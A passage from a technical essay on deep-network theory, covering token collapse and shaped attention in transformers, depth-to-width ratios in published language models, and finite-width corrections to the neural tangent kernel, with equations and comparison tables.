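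*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, proves that without skip connections or feedforward layers the collapse is doubly exponential in depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Skip connections and feedforward layers counteract it, but only partly. Let $\bar\rho$ be the share of the squared signal that lies in the average token, which for a long sequence of equally large tokens is nearly their mean correlation. For a skip coefficient of 1 and linear feedforward layers, the expected sizes that Noci and colleagues derived combine to

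$$\bar\rho_d=\frac{G\,\bar\rho_0}{1+(G-1)\,\bar\rho_0},\qquad G=(1+\gamma^2)^d .$$

With full-strength branches ($\gamma=1$), a share of 0.2 rises to 0.996 after ten blocks. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt d$, $G$ tends to $e$ and the share ends at about 0.40 however deep the network is.

Collapse also blocks the updates to the query and key matrices that would undo it. If all tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the attention weights doesn't affect the output. Noci and colleagues prove that the gradients for the query and key matrices are then zero, although the value matrix still receives a gradient. They also find that the expected squared gradient of an attention layer's output with respect to the value matrix grows linearly with the squared size of the tokens, while for the query and key matrices it grows with the cube of that squared size. They suggest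 this as one reason why transformers train better with optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately.

The same blockage appears in trained networks whose tokens have collapsed. *Force without transmission* (2026) measures gradients in 18 such networks. In 12-block networks, the gradient on a block's attention weights was about 0.008 in the last block and $10^{-8}$ in the first, compared with about 0.07 per block in a healthy network. In 24-block networks, it fell to $2\cdot10^{-11}$ in the first block. Nearly all of the remaining gradient was on the value matrices. By contrast, the gradient of an extra loss term aimed at the collapse was more than 500 times smaller in the last block of a 12-block network than in the first.

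Successfully trained transformers collapse only partly. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) finds groups of tokens that are perfectly aligned with one another in GPT-2 Medium and in image transformers, but the sequence as a whole keeps a rank above one. Trained language models also often direct much of their attention to the first token of a text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) interprets this as a learned way to keep the representations of the other tokens from merging.

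### Attention close to the identity

Uniform averaging changes the covariance by a fixed fraction per layer, so standard attention has no SDE limit, for the same reason as an unmodified ReLU. In *The Shaped Transformer*, Noci and colleagues apply to attention the remedy that Li and colleagues had applied to activation functions, and bring the operation closer to doing nothing as the network widens. For large $T$, the softmax of a row $y$ of scores is

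$$\operatorname{softmax}(y/T)^\beta=\frac1m+\frac{y^\beta-\bar y}{mT}+\frac{(y^\beta-\bar y)^2-\overline{(y-\bar y)^2}}{2mT^2}+\dots,$$

where a bar denotes the average over the row. The first term is the uniform average, which no temperature removes. Shaped attention replaces $A_\ell$ by

$$A_\ell=I+\operatorname{softmax}(Y_\ell/T)-\tfrac1m\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,\qquad T=T_0\sqrt{n\,n_k},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is the matrix of ones and $T_0$ is a constant. The branch coefficients satisfy $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$ and don't change with depth or width.

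Each ingredient removes one source of instability:

- Subtracting $1/m$ removes the uniform average. If the identity is present but the average stays, the average token enters the branch at twice its size, and its expected squared size grows by a factor of $1+3\gamma^2$ per layer.
- Without the identity, centred attention is close to zero. The branch adds almost nothing, and the skip connection shrinks the squared signal by $\lambda^2$ at every layer.
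- The extra $\sqrt n$ in the temperature makes the random part of $A_\ell$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. As with a shaped activation function, its average effect on the covariance is then of order $1/n$ per layer. At the usual temperature that effect would not shrink with width.
- The condition $\lambda^2+\gamma^2=1$ keeps the expected squared size steady apart from these small changes.

In simulations with 150 layers of width 300 and $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, Noci and colleagues removed the changes to $A_\ell$ one or two at a time. The covariance degenerated in every case, and it exploded in the two cases that kept the identity without centring.

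### The SDE for shaped attention

With all the changes in place, the covariance matrix converges in the proportional limit to the solution of

$$d\Phi_t=b(\Phi_t)\,dt+\Sigma(\Phi_t)^{1/2}dB_t ,$$

run for time $\tau=d/n$. The drift looks forbidding in its original form but simplifies once written with the centred covariance $C$, the matrix of scaled inner products between tokens after subtracting the average token from each:

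$$b^{\alpha\beta}=\frac{\gamma^2}{T_0^2}\Big[s\,\Phi^{\alpha\beta}+\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{\alpha\alpha}r^\beta+\Phi^{\beta\beta}r^\alpha\big)\Big],$$

$$s=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{\nu,\kappa}(C^{\nu\kappa})^2,\qquad r^\beta=\frac1m\sum_\nu\Phi^{\beta\nu}\big(C^{\nu\nu}-\bar C\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $C$.

The term with $s$ scales every entry of $\Phi$ at the same rate, so the signal grows but correlations don't change. The terms with $r$ come from the curvature of the exponential in softmax. Tokens far from the average receive more variable scores, and exponentiating a more variable score gives a larger weight on average, so outlying tokens get slightly more attention. If all tokens are equally far from their average, $r$ is zero. Two tokens are always equally far from their midpoint, so with $m=2$ the attention drift affects only the sizes of the tokens. If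 all tokens are identical, $C$ and the drift vanish.

The covariance of the noise is

$$\Sigma=\gamma^2(2-\gamma^2)\,\Sigma_{\text{lin}}+\frac{\gamma^4}{T_0^2}\,\mathcal A ,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{lin}}$ is the noise covariance of a deep linear network. The value matrices produce the first term, which is the noise of any nearly linear residual branch with a single weight matrix. The random queries and keys produce $\mathcal A$. With $G=\Phi C\Phi/m^2$, its entries are

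$$\mathcal A^{\alpha\beta,\delta\omega}=\Phi^{\alpha\delta}G^{\beta\omega}+\Phi^{\alpha\omega}G^{\beta\delta}+\Phi^{\beta\delta}G^{\alpha\omega}+\Phi^{\beta\omega}G^{\alpha\delta}.$$

In a shaped ReLU network the activation function affects only the drift, so this extra noise is specific to attention. It is usually small. For example, with two tokens of size 1 and correlation 0.2, $\gamma^2=\tfrac18$ and $T_0=1$, it raises the noise in a token's size by less than 1%.

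A full block adds a feedforward part with a shaped ReLU. Each part changes the covariance only slightly, so in the limit the order of the parts doesn't matter, and their drifts and noise covariances add. The nearly linear part of the noise is then $\gamma^2(4-\gamma^2)\,\Sigma_{\text{lin}}$ per unit of time, with one block counting as one layer. The ratio $\tau$ and the branch strength $\gamma$ play the same roles as in residual networks with branches of constant strength.

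The attention drift is cubic in $\Phi$, so the signal can explode, as it can with some smooth activation functions. For two orthogonal tokens of size 1 with $T_0=1$ and $\gamma^2=\tfrac12$, the drift alone would make the signal infinite at $\tau=4$. The theorem therefore covers the covariance only until it first exceeds a chosen bound, which can be any finite number. In simulations of 200 layers of width 200, Noci and colleagues could produce instability consistently only when they started with tokens about ten times the usual length and used strong branches. Weaker branches delayed the instability.

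### Simulations and a first training run

To test the limit, Noci and colleagues sampled 4,096 random attention networks with 150 layers of width 200, $\gamma^2=\tfrac18$, $T_0=1$ and a starting correlation of 0.2. The distribution of the final correlation closely matched the SDE's. The spread was wide even with such weak branches. By the formula for $\Sigma$, one standard deviation of noise in either direction moves the correlation from 0.2 to about $-0.21$ or $0.55$.

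They also compared the average correlation between tokens in shaped transformers with that in two unshaped ones, one without LayerNorm and one with the Pre-LN design, which applies LayerNorm to the input of every branch. LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Without it, the tokens became more aligned as depth grew, and Pre-LN helped only marginally. The tokens stayed distinct in shaped transformers.

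A third experiment measured gradients at initialization for next-token prediction on computer code. The original Post-LN design applies LayerNorm after adding the branch to the copied signal. In this design, the gradients of the query matrices vanished with depth but those of the value matrices did not, as the 2022 theory of rank collapse predicts. Shaped attention kept both stable across depth.

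In small experiments, Noci and colleagues trained models with 18 or 24 blocks of width 768 to fill in masked words in English text, for 100,000 steps and with four random seeds. The shaped models had no LayerNorm. Keeping the attention matrix fixed near the identity made training much slower, so they tried two schedules. In the first, the identity and centring terms faded out over 4,000 steps, leaving an ordinary softmax. In the second, training adjusted these terms.

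With 24 blocks, the shaped models reached a test loss of 2.00 under the first schedule and 2.02 to 2.09 under the second, compared with 2.01 for a tuned Pre-LN model. With 18 blocks, they reached 2.03 to 2.07, compared with 2.07 for Pre-LN. The branches had to start weak, at $\gamma\le0.2$, because the loss diverged when they were stronger. At that strength and a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.03, the noise terms act for an effective time of about 0.005, so the random fluctuations that the SDE describes were negligible in these models. The runs show that shaped attention can be trained, but they don't test whether the theory predicts anything about training.

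### Ratios in models that people build

In a transformer, width is the length of each token's vector, and a layer is a whole block. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives $\tau\approx0.008$. The table also includes two later large models, with shapes from *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026), and two small SmolLM2 models from Hugging Face, with shapes from *When More Becomes Less* (2026). The last two columns use the plain ReLU formula, in which the variance of the log-signal is $5\tau$.

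| Model | Layers | Width | $\tau$ | $5\tau$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2020) | 96 | 12,288 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.20 |
| PaLM 540B (2022) | 118 | 18,432 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 80 | 8,192 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| SmolLM2 360M (2024) | 32 | 960 | 0.033 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (2024) | 24 | 2,048 | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 34 | ≈3,200 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
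| SmolLM3 3B (2025) | 36 | ≈2,700 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 32 | ≈4,600 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Granite 4.1 3B (2026) | 40 | ≈2,700 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.27 |

The widths in the last four rows are estimates. I calculated them from the layer and parameter counts in *Inside the Scorer* (2026), using the fact that a transformer with $d$ layers of width $n$ has roughly $12\,d\,n^2$ parameters. The same method overestimates the known widths of the two SmolLM2 models by 1% and 19%. It counts the word embeddings as part of the layers, so the true depth-to-width ratios in the last four rows are probably somewhat larger.

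All these ratios are far below 1. If the plain ReLU formula applied, the squared signal would typically differ from one random draw to another by around 20% in GPT-3 and by around 40 to 50% in the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model. These fluctuations are modest but larger than width-first theory predicts.

The formula is at best a rough guide, partly because it treats a block as a single ReLU layer. A block contains about four weight matrices in sequence, and the feedforward layer between two of them is usually four times as wide as the token vector. A plain chain of three linear layers of width $n$ and one ReLU layer of width $4n$ would have a log-variance of $7.25/n$, compared with $5/n$ for one ReLU layer.

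Skip connections and LayerNorm matter much more, and they have the opposite effect. In a Pre-LN transformer, LayerNorm rescales the input of every branch to a standard size. Each branch then adds a nearly independent random vector of roughly standard size, however large or small the signal carried by the skip connections has become, so later layers don't multiply a random excess from an earlier one. At initialization the final signal is a sum of these vectors, and for one token its $n$ entries are close to independent Gaussians. The logarithm of its squared size therefore has a variance of about $2/n$ at any depth. For GPT-3 this would be 0.00016, about 240 times smaller than the plain ReLU formula gives.

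The correlation between two inputs still accumulates some noise. The branch in layer $\ell$ makes up about $1/\ell$ of the squared signal, and the sum of $1/\ell$ over the layers grows only like $\log d$, so this noise has a variance of order $(\log d)/n$. Standard transformers at initialization therefore largely avoid noise that builds up in proportion to $d/n$. Their problem at great depth is that attention averages the tokens, and extra width does not fix this.

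### Depth against width at a fixed number of parameters

Designers choose a model's shape mainly by experiment. Using $N\approx12\,d\,n^2$ for the number of parameters, the ratio at a fixed budget is

$$\tau\approx\sqrt{\frac{12}{N}}\;d^{3/2},$$

so doubling the depth multiplies it by about 2.8. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, reports that a 40-fold change in shape at a fixed parameter count changed the loss by only a few per cent. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, although their ratios are 0.0014 and 0.03. Only models with fewer than two layers or extremely deep and narrow ones departed clearly from the trend.

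Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, argued that the benefit of extra depth changes at a threshold proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the width. They studied simplified attention networks without softmax, activation functions or normalization, and measured how strongly a network can model dependencies between two groups of tokens. Below the threshold, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if its width grows doubly exponentially with the depth. Above it, extra depth and extra width help about equally. Their experiments with 6 to 48 layers also showed that a network can be too deep for its number of parameters.

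Extrapolating from these runs, they judged most of the smaller GPT-3 models too shallow and the largest slightly too deep. They projected that the best shape would be 80 layers of width 13,500 for 175 billion parameters, and 95 layers of width 30,100 for a trillion.

In a much larger test, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemstones* suite of 22 transformers, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80, each on 350 billion tokens. They found that the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $n\sqrt d$, and set it by that rule. Deeper models did better than shallower ones that used a similar amount of computation. Among the three models with about a billion parameters, accuracy on standard benchmarks was lowest with 8 layers of width 2,560, higher with 18 layers of width 1,792, and highest with 36 layers of width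 1,280.

The wider models did better when compared by computer time, because the software McLeish and colleagues used splits wide layers across processors more efficiently than it runs many layers in sequence. They expect this result to change with other ways of dividing the work. Anyone searching for the best ratio therefore needs to state which resource they are measuring, since the best of these models depended on whether the comparison used arithmetic or time.

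Fahim and Karim reached a more pessimistic view of depth. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth. These are their losses for models of about 1.1 billion parameters, where lower is better:

| Layers × width | $\tau$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 2,560 | 0.005 | 2.847 |
| 24 × 1,792 | 0.013 | 2.821 |
| 48 × 1,280 | 0.038 | 2.839 |
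| 64 × 1,152 | 0.056 | 2.897 |
| 80 × 1,024 | 0.078 | 2.978 |

Near its minimum, the loss varies by less than 1% between 12 and 48 layers, an eightfold range of $\tau$, but it rises quickly beyond 64 layers. This agrees with the results for the billion-parameter Gemstones better than the conclusions suggest, because those models stopped at 36 layers, before the range in which Fahim and Karim saw clear harm.

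Their evidence for a general rule is weaker. The best depth rose from 24 layers at 1.1 billion parameters to 40 at about 3 billion, much faster than their recommended scaling allows. At 7 billion they tried only two shapes, and they report two different parameter counts for the deeper one. They used only one random seed per configuration. They also used one learning rate for all shapes, but this is a smaller flaw at a fixed parameter count, because $n\sqrt d\approx\sqrt{N/12}$ is then constant and the Gemstones rule also assigns every shape the same rate.

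A difference in initial weights may matter more. Fahim and Karim used standard Pre-LN models, whereas McLeish and colleagues gave later layers smaller initial output weights. Fahim and Karim acknowledge that such methods could change the depth at which harm begins. Rules that scale down residual branches as networks get deeper, such as CompleteP, have a similar effect.

Among very small models, greater depth seems to pay off. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared 152 shapes at twelve budgets from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest budget to 40 at the largest, and a fit over all shapes gives

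$$d_*\approx5.3\,\Big(\frac{N}{10^6}\Big)^{0.46},\qquad n_*\propto N^{0.27},$$

so the preferred ratio grows roughly like $N^{0.19}$. Extrapolated to a billion parameters, the fit would call for about 126 layers, a region where Fahim and Karim's losses were already much worse. Sun and colleagues do not recommend their fit for large models. They trained on raw bytes of text with one recipe, and deeper shapes also took more computation at the same parameter count.

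The next table lists the preferred shapes. The entries from Levine and colleagues are projections, and the width in the first row is estimated from the parameter count.

| Source | Parameters | Preferred layers × width | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 50 million | 40 × ≈320 | 0.12 |
| McLeish and colleagues | 1 billion | 36 × 1,280 | 0.028 |
| Fahim and Karim | 1.1 billion | 24 × 1,792 | 0.013 |
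| Levine and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 42 × 1,550 | 0.027 |
| Fahim and Karim | 3.1 billion | 40 × 2,432 | 0.016 |
| Levine and colleagues | 13 billion | 60 × 4,200 | 0.014 |
| Levine and colleagues | 175 billion | 80 × 13,500 | 0.006 |
| Levine and colleagues | 1 trillion | 95 × 30,100 | 0.003 |

These results do not support a single optimal ratio. The preferred value varies about fortyfold across the table and by a factor of two among models of about a billion parameters. It is smaller for large models than for small ones, but it rises with size within the tiny models of Sun and colleagues. In Fahim and Karim's comparisons at 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, the loss is nearly flat over a several-fold range of $\tau$ around the best shapes, which leaves room to choose a shape for other reasons, such as speed. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) reports a similar pattern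 outside language, in several hundred transformers that predict the spectra of stars. Among stable models with at least four layers, the parameter count predicted the error well and the depth-to-width ratio mattered much less, though adding depth led to instability sooner than adding width.

The experiments also provide no evidence that noise from random weights limits depth. If it did, the greatest useful depth would grow in proportion to width, because the noise depends on $d/n$. Fahim and Karim fit a critical depth that grows only like $n^{0.44}$, and they attribute the harm from greater depth to gradients that weaken as they propagate back to the early layers.

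## The first steps of training

A network's random initial weights determine both its untrained outputs and how it responds to its first gradient steps. In plain networks, this response varies between random draws of the weights and changes during training, and both effects grow with $\tau$.

### The tangent kernel and why width freezes it

Take a network with one output $f$ and train it on a single example with input $x'$ and target $y'$, using half the squared error as the loss. Gradient descent with learning rate $\lambda$ moves every parameter $\theta_p$ by $-\lambda\,(f(x')-y')\,\partial f(x')/\partial\theta_p$. To first order in $\lambda$, the output on another input $x$ then changes by

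$$\Delta f(x)=-\lambda\,K(x,x')\,\big(f(x')-y'\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). With several training examples, their contributions add up.

The derivative with respect to a weight is the activation below it times the backward signal above it. Let $g_\ell=\sqrt n\,\partial f/\partial z_\ell$ be the backward signal at layer $\ell$, and $G_\ell=|g_\ell|^2/n$ its squared size. For a single input, the weights contribute

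$$K(x,x)=\sum_{\ell=0}^{d}\Phi_\ell\,G_{\ell+1}.$$

If the input is scaled so that $\Phi_0=1$, every term has mean 1, and the kernel is about as large as the depth.

At infinite width and fixed depth, each $\Phi_\ell$ and $G_\ell$ converges to a constant, so the kernel is not random. It stays fixed during training because a gradient step moves each weight by only about $\lambda/n$. The $n^2$ small changes in a layer together change the output, but they barely shift any single neuron. Roberts and Yaida calculate that the change in a neuron of the last hidden layer after one step has a mean and a variance of order $1/n$.

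With a frozen kernel, the errors on the training examples follow a linear equation and decay exponentially. Roberts and Yaida show that, in this case, many small steps produce the same trained network as one large step with a suitably corrected gradient. Each output neuron learns separately from the others.

### The kernel of a deep ReLU network

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let depth and width grow together. They study plain ReLU networks whose biases start at zero but take part in training, and they look at the kernel $K=K(x,x)$ of one input. Its mean is

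$$\mathbb E[K]=d\Big(\frac12+\frac{|x|^2}{n_{\text{in}}}\Big)$$

at every width, with the $\tfrac12$ coming from the biases. For its fluctuations, and for its change $\Delta K$ after one gradient step on the same input, they find

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K^2]}{\mathbb E[K]^2}\asymp e^{5d/n},\qquad \frac{\big|\mathbb E[\Delta K]\big|}{\mathbb E[K]}\asymp\lambda\,\frac{d^2}{n\,n_{\text{in}}}\,e^{5d/n}.$$

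The sign $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. The results cover one input and a single training step on a batch of one example. Hanin and Nica say it is unclear whether the kernel behaves the same way for larger batches or for pairs of different inputs.

The factor $1/n_{\text{in}}$ in the second formula applies when the length of the input stays fixed as its dimension grows. If the entries are instead of order 1, so that $|x|^2=n_{\text{in}}$, the general formula gives $\lambda d^2/n$. Since $K$ is about $d$, a learning rate of $\lambda=\eta/d$ with $\eta$ near 1 moves the output most of the way to the target in one step. The relative change in the kernel is then of order $\eta\,\tau e^{5\tau}$, which depends on the shape of the network only through $\tau$.

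Both results come from counting paths, as the result for the size of the signal does. $K^2$ involves four paths through the network, which contribute on average only if they form pairs. Whenever the two pairs meet at a neuron, they again contribute a factor of 6, which gives the same rate of $5/n$ per layer.

The change $\Delta K$ also involves four paths, but they must be paired differently at two different layers, so they must meet at least once between those layers. As a result, $\mathbb E[\Delta K]$ has an extra factor of $1/n$ and vanishes at infinite width and fixed depth.

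The same count gives the constants in the proportional limit. With only the weights trained, $|x|^2=n_{\text{in}}$ and $\lambda=\eta/d$, and to first order in $\eta$,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[K^2]}{\mathbb E[K]^2}\to e^{5\tau}\,\frac{1+2A}{3},\qquad \frac{\mathbb E[\Delta K]}{\mathbb E[K]}\to-\frac{2\eta}{3}\,e^{5\tau}(1-A),\qquad A=\frac1{3\tau}-\frac{1-e^{-6\tau}}{18\,\tau^2}.$$

Here $A$ falls from 1 at $\tau=0$ towards 0 as $\tau$ grows. Hanin and Nica infer that the kernel's standard deviation is at least as large as its mean whenever $d/n$ stays away from zero. With these constants, that is true only above $\tau\approx0.18$.

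The change has a negative mean, so on average the kernel shrinks. Hanin and Nica's theorem gives only its size, but their proof contains the minus sign. The target also drops out of this average, because a random network is equally likely to produce $f$ and $-f$. The mean change therefore shows that the kernel moves but not that it adapts to the data. In any one network the target does matter. For small $\tau$, the average relative change among networks that start with output $f$ is about

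$$\tfrac43\,\eta\,\tau\,f\,(y-f).$$

The kernel tends to grow when the output has to move further from zero, and to shrink when it has to move back.

A random kernel makes it harder to choose a learning rate. Each step on a single example multiplies the error by $1-\lambda K$, and the error grows if $\lambda K$ exceeds 2. At $\tau=0.01$ the kernel varies by about 19% between draws, so one learning rate suits nearly all of them. At $\tau=1$ the kernel is far below its mean in most networks and far above it in a few, so a rate small enough to keep the error from growing in those few is much too slow for the rest.

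Hanin and Nica conjecture that there is a regime of "weak feature learning", in which depth $d$ and width $n$ are both large and $d/n$ is small but not zero. A network in this regime would be stable enough to train, and its kernel could still adapt. They base the conjecture on their findings that gradients in plain ReLU networks are unstable unless $d/n$ is small, and that the kernel doesn't change during training when $d/n$ is zero. They do not show that networks in this regime perform better than others.

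### Depth over width as an expansion parameter

Roberts and Yaida build a theory of training for this regime by expanding the trained network's output in powers of the change in its parameters. At infinite width, only the initial output and its first derivatives matter. The first correction, of order $1/n$, also depends on the second and third derivatives, which describe how the kernel changes during training. With this correction, the trained network depends on the learning algorithm, as real networks do, and its hidden layers learn representations.

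The expansion is effectively in powers of $\tau$, and the exact limits for ReLU networks show how accurate the first correction is at different ratios. The table gives the relative variance of the kernel and the size of its mean relative change after one step with $\eta=1$.

| $\tau$ | Variance, exact limit | Variance, first correction ($\tfrac{11}{3}\tau$) | Change, exact limit | Change, first correction ($\tfrac43\tau$) |
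|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0375 | 0.0367 | 0.0138 | 0.0133 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 76 | 3.7 | 71 | 1.3 |

At $\tau=0.01$, the first correction is within a few per cent of the limit. At $\tau=0.1$, it leaves out a fifth of the variance and nearly a third of the change. At $\tau=1$, the correction is useless, and so is the mean, because a few networks with very large kernels dominate the average.

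The corrections are laborious to calculate by hand. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) adapt the diagrams that particle physicists use to organize such expansions. Each diagram stands for one term, and a short list of rules determines which diagrams to draw. They used these rules to derive the first correction to the mean kernel. They tested it on four-layer networks with GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The corrected prediction matched the average over 100,000 random networks from a width of about 20, where the infinite-width kernel was still visibly off.

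For ReLU and other activation functions that scale with their input, they prove that the mean of $K(x,x)$ needs no correction at any order, which agrees with the exact formula for $\mathbb E[K]$ above. The theorem concerns only the mean, so it is consistent with the large fluctuations that Hanin and Nica found. In the diagrams, separate, nonzero terms of order $1/n$ describe how individual networks scatter around the mean. For two different inputs, the mean does need a correction, because the kernel depends on the correlation between the inputs, and finite width changes the distribution of that correlation.

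Guillen and colleagues also prove that if an initialization keeps the signal stable at infinite width, it keeps the statistics of the kernel stable at every order in $1/n$. Here a term is stable if it doesn't grow exponentially with depth at fixed width. A term of order $1/n^k$ can still grow like $d^k$, and the sum of all these terms can be exponential in $d/n$, as in the factor $e^{5d/n}$.

### The optimal ratio in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*

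Roberts and Yaida also use their expansion to estimate the best depth-to-width ratio. They take an untrained network with $D$ outputs, feed it one input, and split the outputs into two halves of $m=D/2$ neurons. They then calculate the mutual information between the halves, a measure of how much one half reveals about the other. It is zero at infinite width, where the outputs are independent. Up to the third power of $\tau$ they find

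$$I\approx\frac{m^2}{8}(\nu\tau)^2-\frac{m^2(10+3m)}{24}(\nu\tau)^3 ,$$

where $\nu$ is 5 for ReLU, 2 for a linear network and $\tfrac23$ for tanh. This expression has its maximum at

$$\tau^*=\frac{4}{(20+3D)\,\nu}.$$

With ten outputs, $\tau^*$ is 0.016 for ReLU, 0.04 for a linear network and 0.12 for tanh. At a width of 1,000, these values correspond to 16, 40 and 120 layers.

The estimate uses mutual information as a stand-in for performance, by analogy with learning methods that maximize it, and does not take data, targets or training into account. It also depends heavily on the number of outputs. For a ReLU classifier with 1,000 classes, $\tau^*$ is about 0.00026, which corresponds to about one layer at a width of 4,000.

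A more serious problem is that the maximum comes from cutting off the series. In the proportional limit, the outputs are independent Gaussians multiplied by a shared random factor $\sqrt\Phi$, and $\log\Phi$ has variance $\nu\tau$. Each half of the outputs is an estimate of $\log\Phi$ with an independent error of variance about $2/m$. Treating these errors as Gaussian gives

$$I\approx-\tfrac12\log(1-\kappa^2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\nu\tau}{\nu\tau+2/m},$$

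whose first two terms match the series above when $m$ is large. This function has no maximum and rises with $\tau$ throughout. Even without the Gaussian approximation, the mutual information grows without bound, at least as fast as $\tfrac12\log\tau$ up to a constant. What $\tau^*$ does mark, roughly, is the point where the shared random factor becomes visible above the noise in the individual outputs, and there the series stops being accurate.

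Roberts and Yaida apply the same criterion to residual networks with a skip coefficient $\alpha$ and a branch coefficient $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. For ReLU they get $\nu=(1-\alpha^2)(5-\alpha^2)$, which falls as $\alpha$ rises, and they conclude that skip connections allow deeper networks. But they derive this $\nu$ by treating the layers as independent. Correlation between layers raises $\nu$ from 2.25 to about 5.4 at $\alpha^2=\tfrac12$, so for ReLU their argument holds only when the branches are weak.

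### The backward pass as a stochastic equation

Mufan Li, Boris Hanin and Lorenzo Noci analyze the first gradient step in the proportional limit without expanding in $\tau$. Li presented the work in a 2026 talk. The simplest case is a deep linear network with one input, one output $f$ and $\Phi_0=1$.

The forward pass gives the equation $d\Phi_t=\sqrt2\,\Phi_t\,dB_t$. The backward pass is harder because it reuses the same matrices:

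$$z_{\ell+1}=\tfrac1{\sqrt n}W_\ell\,z_\ell,\qquad g_\ell=\tfrac1{\sqrt n}W_\ell^\top g_{\ell+1}.$$

Once the forward pass is known, $W_\ell$ is no longer a matrix of independent Gaussians. A technique called Gaussian conditioning deals with this. The forward pass depends on $W_\ell$ only through $W_\ell z_\ell$, so the part of $W_\ell$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $z_\ell$ keeps its original distribution, and one can replace it with an independent copy.

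The backward signal $g_\ell$ therefore has two parts. The part perpendicular to $z_\ell$ is fresh noise. The forward pass fixes the part along $z_\ell$, because in a linear network the inner product $\langle z_\ell,g_\ell\rangle/\sqrt n$ equals the output $f$ in every layer. Adding the squares of the two parts gives

$$G_\ell=G_{\ell+1}\,\frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n}+\frac{f^2}{n\,\Phi_\ell}.$$

The squared size $G$ of the backward signal therefore starts at 1 at the output and, moving back through the layers, follows a stochastic equation with drift $f^2/\Phi-G$ and noise $\sqrt2\,G\,dB$. The drift averages to zero over random networks, but it makes the backward pass depend on the forward pass of the same network. At fixed depth this dependence is negligible because its effect is of order $1/n$ per layer, but over $\tau n$ layers the effect adds up to order $\tau$. In the residual networks that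 Yao and colleagues studied, the effect stays small at any depth.

With both signals in hand, the kernel has the limit

$$\frac{K}{d}\to\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau\Phi_t\,G_t\,dt ,$$

which is random for every $\tau>0$. The limit is finite only because the kernel is divided by the depth, and so the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$. Li writes it as $\eta/d$, with $\eta$ independent of the size of the network.

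### What one step does to the covariance

After one step with this learning rate, each layer's activations change by a vector $\Delta z_\ell$. Three numbers per layer describe it:

- $R=\langle\Delta z,g\rangle/\sqrt n$, the change in the output caused by the weight updates up to that layer, to first order;
- $S=\langle\Delta z,z\rangle/n$, the overlap of the change with the old activations;
- $V=|\Delta z|^2/n$, the mean squared change of a neuron.

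The covariance $\Phi$ changes by $2S+V$. All three numbers follow stochastic equations, driven by

$$dR_t=\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,(y-f)\,\Phi_t\,G_t\,dt .$$

Li's slides have $f-y$ in this equation, but gradient descent requires $y-f$. The equations for $S$ and $V$ are long, but for small $\tau$, where $\Phi$ and $G$ stay near 1, they reduce to

$$dS=f\,R\,dt+\sqrt V\,dB,\qquad dV=R^2\,dt .$$

Solving them gives the change in the covariance of the last hidden layer. With $r=y-f$ and a standard Gaussian $\xi$,

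$$\Delta\Phi\approx\eta\,\tau\,r\Big(f+\frac{\xi}{\sqrt3}\Big)+\frac{\eta^2r^2\tau}{3}.$$

The change depends on the target through $r$, so the hidden layer responds to the data. The part that depends on the random draw is comparable in size to the systematic part. All the terms are proportional to $\tau$, so the kernel becomes frozen as $\tau\to0$, as in infinite-width theory. For $\tau=0.01$, $\eta=1$, $f=1$ and $y=2$, one step raises $\Phi$ by about 1.3%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points.

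Mukherjee (2025), in *STAT 946*, a set of student notes on a lecture by Li, records the version for several inputs and a shaped ReLU with slopes $1+c_\pm/\sqrt n$. The kernel for two inputs is again an integral over depth of $\Phi^{\alpha\beta}G^{\alpha\beta}$. The bend in the activation function adds a drift to the overlap between the two backward signals, which simplifies to

$$-\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\,\theta\,G^{\alpha\beta},$$

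where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs' activations. In the forward pass the bend pulls activations together, while in the backward pass it pulls the gradients apart. The error on one training example changes the activations of another input in proportion to how similar the two are at that layer.

### Small weight changes and large kernel changes

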